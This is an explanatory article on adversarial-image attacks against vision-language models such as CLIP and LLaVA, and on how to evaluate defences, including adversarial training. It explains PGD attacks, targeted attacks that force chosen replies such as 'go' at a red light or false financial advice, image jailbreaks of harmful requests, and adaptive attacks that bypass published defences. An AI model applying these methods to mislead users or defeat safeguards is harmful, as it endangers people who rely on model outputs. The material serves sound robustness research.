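# Defending vision-language models against adversarial images, and why small attack studies leave defences out

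## Adversarial images and the models they fool

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that a model misreads it, though to a person it looks like the original. Researchers have known of the effect since 2014, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues adjusted the pixels of several correctly classified photographs until an image classifier labelled every one an ostrich. NVIDIA's guide for developers, *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, uses this as its historical example. Classifiers of that period picked from a fixed list of labels. Vision-language models, which take images and text together, have the same weakness and a far wider range of outputs.

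Researchers have proposed many defences. Some train the model on adversarial images, some clean the image before it reaches the model, and some correct the model's internal features or its answers while it runs. Showing that a defence works is usually harder than showing that an undefended model fails.

### Models that match and models that answer

Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced CLIP, a model that matches pictures with texts, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Its image encoder is a neural network that turns pixels into a list of numbers, the image's features. A text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. CLIP measures the similarity of an image and a text by the cosine of the angle between their lists, treated as vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Radford and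 colleagues trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs, compares every image with every text, and adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N false ones. The batches held 32,768 pairs, so each step included more than a billion false ones.

A trained CLIP can sort pictures into classes it was never explicitly taught. The user writes one candidate caption per class, such as "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a train", and takes the caption closest to the picture:

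$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_k \; \cos\big(\phi(x), \psi(t_k)\big)$$

Here φ is the image encoder, ψ is the text encoder and t_k is the k-th caption. To cause an error, an attacker only has to change the image x until φ(x) points closer to the embedding of a wrong caption than to that of the right one.

LLaVA is an early open example of an answering model, which replies in words. To build it, Liu, Li and colleagues (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023) joined CLIP's image encoder to a language model, Vicuna, with a single trainable matrix. The matrix converts image features into vectors of the kind the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them along with the user's question. Liu and colleagues trained the matrix and the language model but kept the encoder frozen, so LLaVA contains an exact copy of CLIP's encoder. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field,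 treats this combination of a strong frozen encoder, a shallow connector and a conversational language model as a minimal template for visual assistants.

### One encoder, many models

The encoder determines what visual information the language model gets, as Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) put it in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*. If a perturbation corrupts the encoder's features, the language model has no other visual input with which to correct them. Developers also reuse encoders. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, another open model that answers questions about images, have different language models and connectors but use the same frozen CLIP encoder.

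Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, made adversarial images against OpenFlamingo and gave them to LLaVA. LLaVA's score on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption resembles human ones, fell from 115.5 to 25.5. Images made against LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, computed perturbations on the CLIP encoder without using the language models, and the same two models' scores dropped to 3.7 and 3.6.

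The weakness is mostly limited to models that share the same encoder, though. When Mei and colleagues gave images made using CLIP to Qwen-VL, which has a different, larger CLIP-type encoder, its score fell only from 138.5 to 131.2, even though they had doubled the permitted size of the perturbation. MiniGPT-4, which uses yet another encoder, had an intermediate drop, from 96.7 to 55.2. A likely reason, given in *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), is that two encoders can give weight to different regions of the same picture, so a perturbation computed for one may miss the regions that matter to the other.

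Developers of newer models no longer freeze the encoder. According to the summary in *A failure of Imagination* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL's encoder was first trained in the style of CLIP, then trained further with the rest of the model. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder that starts from the public weights of SigLIP-2, a later model in CLIP's line, and changes over roughly two trillion tokens of joint training. An attacker who downloads SigLIP-2 therefore has an earlier version of the deployed encoder rather than an exact copy. The results for LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, where the copy was exact, probably overstate how well an attack would transfer to these newer models.

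### The attack as a maximisation problem

A digital image normally stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most that any one value may change, as a fraction of that range. A budget of 4/255 allows a change of up to four levels in either direction. Schlarmann and colleagues call perturbations at 2/255 completely imperceptible and think that an attentive user could notice 4/255. Both the budgets and the notation vary a good deal between papers. The smallest budget in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) is 0.05, or nearly 13/255.

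Within the budget, the attacker looks for the most damaging perturbation δ. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a constrained maximisation:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the correct answer y. θ stands for the model's weights, x for the original picture, and ‖δ‖∞ for the largest change to any single value in the picture. Training lowers the loss by changing the weights, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and raises the loss by changing the picture. For an answering model, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, given the picture and question. Attacks on the encoder alone push the features of the altered picture away from those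 of the original, so they need neither a question nor an answer.

Nobody can solve this maximisation exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for every colour value, the direction of change that would increase the loss. PGD moves each value a small step α in that direction, the projection Π brings any value that has left the budget back within it, and the process repeats. (The method is called "descent" because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative.) Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several test images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much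 better. Their evidence came from small classifiers of handwritten digits and thumbnail photographs, so it supports using PGD as a benchmark for today's models but doesn't guarantee that PGD finds the worst case.

PGD needs gradients, so the attacker's level of access to the model matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights, and must either submit images and study the replies or build adversarial images on a similar public model and hope they transfer. NVIDIA calls these two kinds of attack open-box and closed-box. Labels for partial access vary. Mei and colleagues call their attack grey-box because it uses only the encoder's weights, while Zini and colleagues call the same level of access white-box.

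### Why small changes add up

It may seem odd that four brightness levels out of 255 could matter. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, answered with arithmetic. Take the input size common for CLIP, a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel it contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Suppose that a model computed a score in the simplest way, by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the products. An attacker who raises every value that has a positive weight by ε, and lowers every value that has a negative weight by ε, shifts the score by

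$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

where n is the number of values and m the average size of a weight. With ε = 4/255 and n = 150,528, the product εn is about 2,361. The shift equals what the attacker would get by switching some 2,361 average values from zero to full brightness, yet no single value has moved by more than 1.6 percent of its range. If the average weight is 0.01, the score moves by 23.6.

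Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by ε, the changes mostly cancel. The expected shift is zero, and for weights of equal size the typical shift is εm√n, about 0.06 in the example, or 388 times smaller than the attacker's. A model can therefore be quite steady under camera noise and still fail on a chosen pattern that is no stronger.

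Image encoders are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough over short distances for small pixel changes to add up in much the same way. They supported this with a one-step attack that would be optimal against a truly linear model. One of their digit classifiers misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered digits, though at a budget of 0.25, and only stark black-and-white digits stay easy to read after changes that large. CLIP is more fragile, and Fu and Zhang (2026) report in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* that a budget of 1/255 is enough to make its predictions collapse.

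### Wrong answers, chosen answers, harmful answers

An untargeted attack has the least demanding aim, which is to cause any wrong answer. Zini and colleagues tried this on four open answering models. At their smallest budget, every model's description of the altered picture failed to match that of the original in at least 93 percent of cases.

A targeted attack must make the model give an answer the attacker chose in advance. NVIDIA's demonstration uses a photograph of a red traffic light and the fixed question "should I stop or go?". A small perturbation changes the reply of PaliGemma 2, an open model from Google, from "stop" to "go". With only two sensible replies, forcing an error is the same as forcing a particular error. But the model can output any word in its vocabulary, and the same method also made it reply "eject", which the designer of a driving system might never have planned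 for.

Studies disagree widely on how hard targeted attacks are. Zini and colleagues tried to make models describe one random picture as another and succeeded in 2 to 41 percent of cases at their smallest budget, depending on the model. Schlarmann and colleagues, with a budget of only 2/255, made LLaVA output each of six chosen sentences, including false financial advice and a link to a website, on all 25 pictures they tried. The two studies used different models and targets, but Schlarmann and colleagues also ran 10,000 steps through the whole model, while Zini and colleagues ran 50 through the encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues' own attack was much less successful with 500 steps, so a low success rate can mean either that the model is resistant or that the attack was weak.

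The third aim, commonly called a jailbreak, is to get a harmful answer that the model would otherwise refuse to give. In the traffic-light and false-advice cases, the victim is a user who trusts the model's reply about someone else's picture, so the perturbation has to stay hidden. A jailbreaker may well be the user and have no one to hide it from, so perturbation budgets tend to be larger. When Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA 40 harmful requests, it produced harmful output for 12 with an unaltered picture, 24 at a budget of 16/255 and 36 at 64/255. Any report of the attack should include the 12 as a baseline, because they needed no perturbation.

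### Keeping score

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget, and it is hard to interpret unless both are stated. Attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attacker gets the intended effect. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly. Under attack, it still classifies 20 of those 80 correctly, and the 20 it originally got wrong stay wrong. Clean accuracy is 80 percent and robust accuracy is 20 percent. The attack success rate is 75 percent if it covers only the images the model originally got right (60 of 80), and 80 percent if it counts every image that ends up wrong (80 of 100).

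Free-form answers also need a rule for what counts as success. Schlarmann and colleagues required the exact target sentence to appear in the output. Zini and colleagues had a second language model decide whether two descriptions meant the same thing. This test is more forgiving, but the second model can make mistakes of its own.

The usual measure for captions is CIDEr, from Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), *CIDEr*. It breaks the model's caption and several human captions of the same picture into runs of one to four words, and gives less weight to runs that appear across many pictures. It then averages the cosine similarity between the model's caption and each human one. In the paper's tests, CIDEr matched human judgments of which of two captions was closer to the consensus in 84 percent of cases. Scores are not percentages and can exceed 100; LLaVA scores 115.5 on clean pictures. A drop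 from 115.5 to 3.7 means that the captions have lost nearly all overlap with what people wrote, but the score can't distinguish gibberish from a fluent, false description.

Two kinds of study use these measures. One is the attack-only baseline, which tests only how often a fixed attack fools an undefended model. Zini and colleagues' recent study of four open models is an example.

A defence evaluation tests a model together with its defence, on both clean and attacked images. For instance, Schlarmann and colleagues replaced LLaVA's encoder with hardened versions and ran their attacks from scratch against each one.

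## What it takes to show that a defence works

A researcher can show that a model is vulnerable with one successful attack, but showing that a defence works requires establishing that no permitted attack succeeds, and nobody can try them all. Defences are therefore hard to evaluate, and many published ones failed as soon as someone else attacked them.

### The form of a defence claim

A claim that a defence works has to specify which attackers it covers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) calls this specification a threat model. It states the attacker's goal (targeted or untargeted), what the attacker can do, and what the attacker knows about the weights, the defence and any random numbers the defence uses. For images, the limits on what the attacker can do are mostly the perturbation budget and sometimes also a limit on computing. Without a threat model,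 a claim is either untestable or trivially false, since an unrestricted attacker could swap the picture for a different one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives an example of a complete claim: 90 percent accuracy within a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), against an attacker with full white-box access.

Let 𝒜 be the set of all attacks that the threat model permits. An attack a turns a test image xᵢ, whose correct label is yᵢ, into an altered image a(xᵢ). For a defended model f and N test images, the claim that robust accuracy is at least r means

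$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i))=y_i\big]\;\ge\; r$$

The term in brackets is 1 if the model still classifies the image correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Because of the minimum, an image counts only if it survives every permitted attack. A researcher who runs a single attack a measures something else:

$$R_a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i))=y_i\big]\;\ge\; R$$

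Accuracy under a single attack, R_a, is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, R, because any image the model classifies correctly under all attacks is also classified correctly under that one. If the model classifies 70 percent of the images correctly under PGD, its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 70 percent.

A lower bound on a defence's robustness requires a mathematical proof. Carlini and colleagues recommend proofs wherever they are feasible. In 2019, though, the proof methods worked mostly for networks designed to be proved robust, and they guaranteed far less robustness than the best unproved defences appeared to have. Such a proof also holds only for the specific images for which it was carried out.

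Random testing cannot replace testing with deliberate attacks. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of hitting a failure, but an attacker who searches for one may find it quickly.

### Attacks that ignore the defence and attacks that target it

In a defence-unaware attack, the researcher computes the adversarial images against the undefended model and adds the defence only afterwards. Su and Balogh (2025) used such an attack for the main test of *ATAC*, their test-time defence for CLIP. ATAC compares an image's features with those of five flipped or rotated copies. If the differences all point in roughly the same direction, it treats the image as adversarial and shifts the features along that direction. They ran PGD on plain CLIP at a budget of 4/255 and then passed the images through ATAC. On CIFAR-100, a collection of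 small photographs in 100 classes, plain CLIP got almost none of the attacked images right, and adding ATAC raised its accuracy on them to 86.27 percent.

A transferred attack is built on one model and used on another. Defence-unaware attacks are one kind, because they are built on the undefended original and used on the defended model. But an attacker who knows all about a defence may also transfer an attack, because the defended model's gradients are useless for building one.

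Athalye and colleagues describe thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each colour value with a string of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The defence's designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image collection, at a budget of 0.031. They measured this using a white-box attack they had devised for the purpose. Accuracy fell to 67 percent on images made against a separate model that had adversarial training but no thermometer encoding.

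Transferred attacks are a fairly weak test, however. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that two networks with the same architecture can develop very different internal representations if their training starts from different random weights. The best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't refute a claim of robust accuracy below about 50 percent.

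A defence-aware attack targets the model and its defence together. Su and Balogh designed two against ATAC. The more effective one alters the picture so that the differences between copies line up, which triggers ATAC's correction, while maximising the error of the whole system, including the correction. With the budget still at 4/255, accuracy fell from 86.27 to 5.83 percent on CIFAR-100 and from 76.67 to 7.21 percent on average over six datasets. Su and Balogh ran the same comparison on TTC, an earlier test-time defence, and its average accuracy fell from 16.46 to 1.28 percent.

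### How a weak defence can look strong

PGD follows the gradient of the loss. A defence can therefore stop PGD by making the gradient useless, without removing the adversarial images, which an attacker can still find by other methods. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence whose designers masked the gradient on purpose. Each layer of the network passes on only its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture alters which values are largest, and the output jumps. As the size of the change increases, the loss stays nearly flat for short stretches and jumps between them. The gradient gives only the slope of the current stretch, not the location or size of the jumps.

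The defence's designers reported 50.0 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the gradient at a point with an average over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the picture, which smooths out the plateaus and gives the attack a slope to follow. After 100 steps of this attack, accuracy was 0.16 percent.

Masking can also happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) documents it in two-class image classifiers trained on voting data, which are often so confident that the computer rounds their output to exactly [1, 0] or [0, 1]. With the usual loss, the gradient that flows back from the output is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. For a correct prediction rounded to [1, 0], this is [1, 0] − [1, 0] = [0, 0], so PGD has no gradient to follow. A different loss function avoids the problem.

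Randomness causes trouble of another kind. One defence that Athalye and colleagues studied resizes each 299-pixel-wide picture to a random size and pads it with zeros at a random position, giving 12,528 possible versions. An attacker who computes the gradient for one version gets a perturbation that fits that version and may fail on the next. The remedy is to average the gradient over many random transformations t at every step:

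$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x)),y)\big]\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_x L\big(f(t_j(x)),y\big)$$

The resizing defence's designers tested it with an attack on a small, fixed set of resized versions of each picture, which left the model 32.8 percent accurate. They dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues sampled new versions at each step of their attack and reduced accuracy to zero. They counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the picture ten times out of ten.

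Some defences contain a step with no derivative at all, such as JPEG compression or the rounding in thermometer encoding. Athalye and colleagues' answer relies on the fact that a cleaning step g usually returns a picture close to the one it received. The attacker runs g normally when computing the model's output, but treats it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \;\approx\; \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

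The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. For thermometer encoding, the attack used a smooth stand-in for the rounding, and accuracy fell to 30 percent from the 80 percent the designers had reported. An adversarially trained model without the encoding scored around 50 percent at the same budget, so the encoding had made the model less robust. Defences that run their own optimisation on every image pose a related difficulty, because a gradient passed back through many steps tends to vanish or explode.

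Designers now often address masking directly. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) argues that its defence gives attackers valid gradients because it contains no random or non-differentiable steps. That rules out two common causes of masking, but not the rounding problem in the voting classifiers, which were differentiable in theory. Such design arguments therefore still need experiments to support them.

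### What re-testing found

Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Each paper argued that its defence had white-box robustness, but without a proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. Their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, each under the threat model its designers had chosen. The partially defeated defence uses an image generator to redraw handwritten digits before classifying them, and the attack on it succeeded 45 percent of the time.

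Both of the remaining papers used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness reported in either one. Mądry and colleagues' method kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and the other kept 15 percent at about half that budget. Both figures were modest compared with those claimed for several of the broken defences.

Even defence-aware testing can miss attacks that break a defence. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defence papers that included such testing rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They selected thirteen recent defences from three major conferences and circumvented every one with existing techniques, although almost all had been tested this way. The designers had often reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without adapting it to their own, or had maximised a loss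 that didn't track whether the attack succeeded.

One of the thirteen defences illustrates the second mistake. It adds random noise to a picture and rejects the picture as adversarial if the model's scores change too much. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4 percent of attacks. PGD makes the model unusually confident in the wrong answer, which the defence detects. Tramèr and colleagues instead adjusted the picture until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. The defence then caught 17 or 10 percent of the attacked images, depending on the version. When they also averaged over the noise, it caught none.

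Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so their breaking all thirteen doesn't show what share of published defences fail. They also don't claim that the underlying techniques are worthless, only that the evaluations didn't support the reported numbers. Still, they picked the defences before knowing the results, and in all but one case the designers acknowledged that the attacks worked. Defences that clean images with diffusion models, a later idea, also scored lower when re-tested. The pattern extends to language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve defences, most with success rates above 90 percent, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero.

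### Scoring each image against its worst attack

Since every attack gives an upper bound, a careful evaluator runs several. The results then have to be combined, and the obvious way of doing it is too generous. Suppose three attacks each leave six of ten images correctly classified:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 6 |
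| Attack B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 6 |
| Attack C | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | 6 |
| All three | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 3 |

An evaluator who reports the accuracy under the strongest single attack will write 60 percent. But an attacker with all three methods can use whichever works on the picture at hand, and only images 1, 2 and 3 survive that. Athalye and colleagues' rule is to score each image against the best attack on it and average afterwards, which gives 30 percent. In symbols, the rule puts the minimum inside the average, as in the definition of R:

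$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\min_{a} s_{i,a}\;\le\;\min_{a}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}s_{i,a}$$

where s is 1 for a tick and 0 for a cross. The left side is still an upper bound on R, because the three attacks are only part of 𝒜, but it is a tighter one.

The gap between the per-image figure and the figure for the strongest single attack depends on how much the attacks differ. Carlini and colleagues observe that in practice the two are often close, and that adding near-copies of PGD achieves little. They also favour per-image scoring because it gives each defence a single number, which avoids comparisons where one defence does better against attack X and another against attack Y. These numbers are comparable as long as the threat models match.

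### Checking the attack before trusting the score

A defence may score well because it is strong or because the attack used to test it is broken. Carlini and colleagues propose several sanity checks to tell these cases apart, mostly based on relationships that must hold for any working attack.

An evaluator can check whether an attack ran for long enough by doubling the number of steps. If the success rate still rises, the attack needed more steps. At a budget of 8/255, white-box attacks on common image datasets generally stop improving within 100 or 1,000 steps, though in one case researchers needed a million. The original evaluation of the k-largest-values defence used between 20 and 40. More steps should not weaken an attack, so PGD, which takes many steps, should beat a one-step attack. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck.

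Accuracy should also fall as the budget grows, since a larger budget permits everything a smaller one does. The voting classifiers failed this check because, for one network, the results of a PGD-type attack did not change steadily in one direction as the budget increased. With an unlimited budget, accuracy should reach zero, because the attacker can replace the picture with one from another class. A budget of 0.5, half the full range, is enough to turn every picture the same uniform grey, at which point the model can do no better than guess.

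Other checks compare kinds of attack. An attacker with the model's weights can do anything that one without them can, so white-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones. Thermometer encoding failed this check, because its accuracy was 80 percent under the white-box attack but 67 percent under a black-box transfer attack. Attacks can also be compared with random search. If PGD finds no perturbation that fools the model but one of 100,000 random perturbations does, PGD isn't working properly.

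ATAC's results show what these checks can reveal in a vision-language model. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 52.65 percent on clean images and 86.27 percent on attacked ones. True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged. Su and Balogh noticed the anomaly and investigated it by raising the attack budget to 127.5/255, which is enough to turn every image grey. Accuracy rose to 95.05 percent, although guessing would give only about 1 percent.

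Their explanation is that ordinary PGD pushes an image's features directly away from the correct class, so the direction of the push reveals the correct class, and ATAC exploits this. When they tried a targeted version of PGD, which pushes towards a chosen wrong class, accuracy dropped to 18.02 percent. The targeted attack removed most of the apparent robustness, although no one had yet designed an attack against ATAC itself.

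Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence could pass every check on their list and still be useless, and that some of the strongest defences of the time didn't pass them all.

### The dispute over what attackers know

Designers of test-time defences for CLIP often rely on defence-unaware attacks for their main results and argue that this is realistic. In *R-TPT*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) computed their adversarial images on CLIP before applying the defence, arguing that attackers use open-source models and "have no idea about the victim model's algorithm". In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, which introduced TTC, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) assumed an attacker who has the deployed model's weights and gradients but doesn't know how the end user processes a picture before classifying it. In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) followed the same protocol and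 described it as a realistic deployment scenario.

This argument has some merit. A company that uses CLIP can hardly hide it, because there are few models to choose from, but it doesn't have to publish its preprocessing. Some attackers have no particular victim and release images that fool the public model. Carlini and colleagues themselves accept that a study's purpose should shape its threat model, and that a study of a particular spam filter needs a different evaluation from one of a self-driving car's vision.

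Carlini and colleagues argue that testing a defence against attackers who don't know about it isn't enough. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, an 1883 rule of cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image qualify, but the design of a defence doesn't, because a company can't invent a new method each time someone learns the old one. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to unaware attackers an "absolute bare-minimum". Carlini and Wagner used such attackers in a 2017 paper to show that some defences failed even against them, and both now discourage others from citing that paper to justify testing this way.

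Sheng and colleagues' premise is that attackers can guess the model because deployers choose from a short list. This also weakens their case, because attackers could guess the defence in the same way. Deployers who want a ready-made test-time defence have a short list too, and Sheng and colleagues have published the code for theirs. Xing and colleagues are more guarded. They concede that defence-aware attacks can circumvent test-time defences, and they discuss possible attacks on their own defence.

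Malik and colleagues give a further reason for testing with an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. They argue that this is appropriate because their method uses noise only to detect attacks. It adds strong noise to a picture, measures how far the features move, and applies an existing defence to the original picture only if they move a lot. But the noise-based test that Tramèr and colleagues broke was also only a detector. Its failure shows that detectors need testing against attackers who know about them as much as other defences do, though it doesn't mean that Malik and colleagues' detector would fail, because the broken test examined the scores of a classifier for small images rather than CLIP's features.

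A similar disagreement exists over computing power. Su and Balogh count it in ATAC's favour that a defence-aware attack takes about 0.65 seconds per image, compared with 0.15 for TTC. Athalye and colleagues would give no credit for this, because they don't consider a defence more robust if it makes an attacker wait ten seconds instead of one. A limit on computing is meaningful only if real attackers lack the resources to exceed it.

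The two assumptions about knowledge support different conclusions. An attacker who knows the defence can still use every image that an unaware attacker would produce, so

$$R_{\text{aware}} \le R_{\text{unaware}}$$

A low score under a defence-unaware attack therefore shows that the defence fails, whether or not attackers know about it. A high score shows only how accurate the defended model is on images that this attack produces against the public model at this budget. That may be useful to a website that receives such images in bulk, but it doesn't show how the model would perform once attackers adapt to the defence. A high score under a well-designed defence-aware attack supports a claim about both attackers who adapt and those who don't, though it remains an upper bound that a better attack may lower. Su and Balogh report that ATAC scored 76.67 percent under a defence-unaware attack and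 7.21 percent under a defence-aware one. In their abstract, they claim an improvement of nearly 50 percent on the first kind of test but only "nontrivial robustness" on the second.

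## Training the image encoder on adversarial images

Adversarial training includes adversarial images in a model's training. Both defences that survived Athalye and colleagues' 2018 re-test used it. Researchers who apply it to CLIP usually start from the finished model and fine-tune only the image encoder, which means training it a little further.

### One training step

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the training pictures. Mądry and colleagues' version looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst altered copy of each picture:

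$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is training. Each training step does both in turn. The training program draws a batch of images, holds the weights fixed and runs a few steps of PGD on every image. It then holds the altered images fixed and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on those images. The next training step needs a new attack because the altered images were made against the old weights.

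Adversarial training updates the weights as if the perturbation were fixed, even though the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem (1966) justifies this, and *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) cites it for this purpose. Roughly, if δ is the true maximiser, the gradient of the maximised loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss with δ held fixed. PGD finds only an approximate maximiser, so training with a weak attack updates the weights using a perturbation milder than the worst case.

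Adversarial training is slow because each PGD step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, as the weight update does. With ten PGD steps, a training step takes about eleven such passes instead of one. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual increase in computing at five to ten times. Researchers therefore train on short attacks and keep the strongest ones for testing.

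### TeCoA: holding the image near its caption

CLIP's main attraction is that it recognises classes nobody trained it on. According to the review *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), standard adversarial training destroys this ability because it breaks the alignment between image features and text features. In 2022 Mao and colleagues proposed a remedy called TeCoA, for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, which puts the captions into the loss:

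$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(\phi,x,y)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_k))}}$$

Here z is the altered picture, t_y is the caption of its true class, and the sum runs over the captions of all K classes. The loss is low when the altered picture's features are closer to those of the right caption than to those of the wrong ones. Training changes the image encoder φ but not the text encoder ψ.

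Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP in this way on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and found two problems. First, the loss contains only ImageNet's 1,000 captions, so the features can drift relative to every other text. With a training budget of 2/255, clean accuracy rose from 74.9 to 80.2 percent on ImageNet but fell from an average of 73.1 to 60.0 percent on 13 other datasets. On one of these, a set of car models, it fell from 77.9 to 50.1 percent.

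The second problem is that TeCoA's loss uses cosines, which depend only on a vector's direction, so training can double the length of a feature vector without changing the loss. This is harmless when CLIP matches pictures to captions, because that also uses cosines. But LLaVA's connecting matrix takes the features at their full length, and its designers fitted it to the lengths that the original encoder produced.

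### FARE: holding the features where they were

In 2024 Schlarmann and colleagues proposed a loss that avoids both problems by leaving out captions and labels altogether. They called the method FARE, for fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

φ_Org is a frozen copy of the original encoder. The loss is the squared distance between the new encoder's features of the attacked picture and the old encoder's features of the clean one. The unaltered picture is also within the budget, since z may equal x. A low loss therefore means that the new encoder gives nearly the old features for clean pictures as well as attacked ones.

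This is why the new encoder can go into an answering model without retraining the rest. LLaVA's matrix and language model were trained to work with φ_Org(x), so they can stay as they are if the new encoder produces almost the same vector, whether or not someone has tampered with the picture.

The same holds for matching pictures with captions. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that keeping the features close also keeps every cosine close. For any two feature vectors u and v and any caption vector w,

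$$|\cos(u,w)-\cos(v,w)|\;\le\;\left\|\frac{u}{\|u\|}-\frac{v}{\|v\|}\right\|\;\le\;\frac{2\,\|u-v\|}{\|u\|}$$

The first inequality holds because a cosine is a dot product with a vector of length one. The second follows from splitting the difference into a change of direction and a change of length, each at most ‖u − v‖/‖u‖. If the original features have length 10 and the new ones lie 0.5 away, no caption's cosine can change by more than 0.1. The bound holds even for captions that never appeared in training, which TeCoA's loss does not guarantee. But it is useful only when the distance is small, and training doesn't guarantee that for new images.

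Schlarmann and colleagues trained for only two epochs on ImageNet, ignoring its labels and using ten PGD steps per image. They estimated that this took about 0.2 percent of the compute used for CLIP's original training, and a rough count gives a similar figure. Two epochs over 1.28 million images, with eleven network passes per image, make about 28 million passes, while CLIP's 32 epochs over 400 million images make 12.8 billion. They trained one encoder at a budget of 2/255 and another at 4/255, and did the same for TeCoA.

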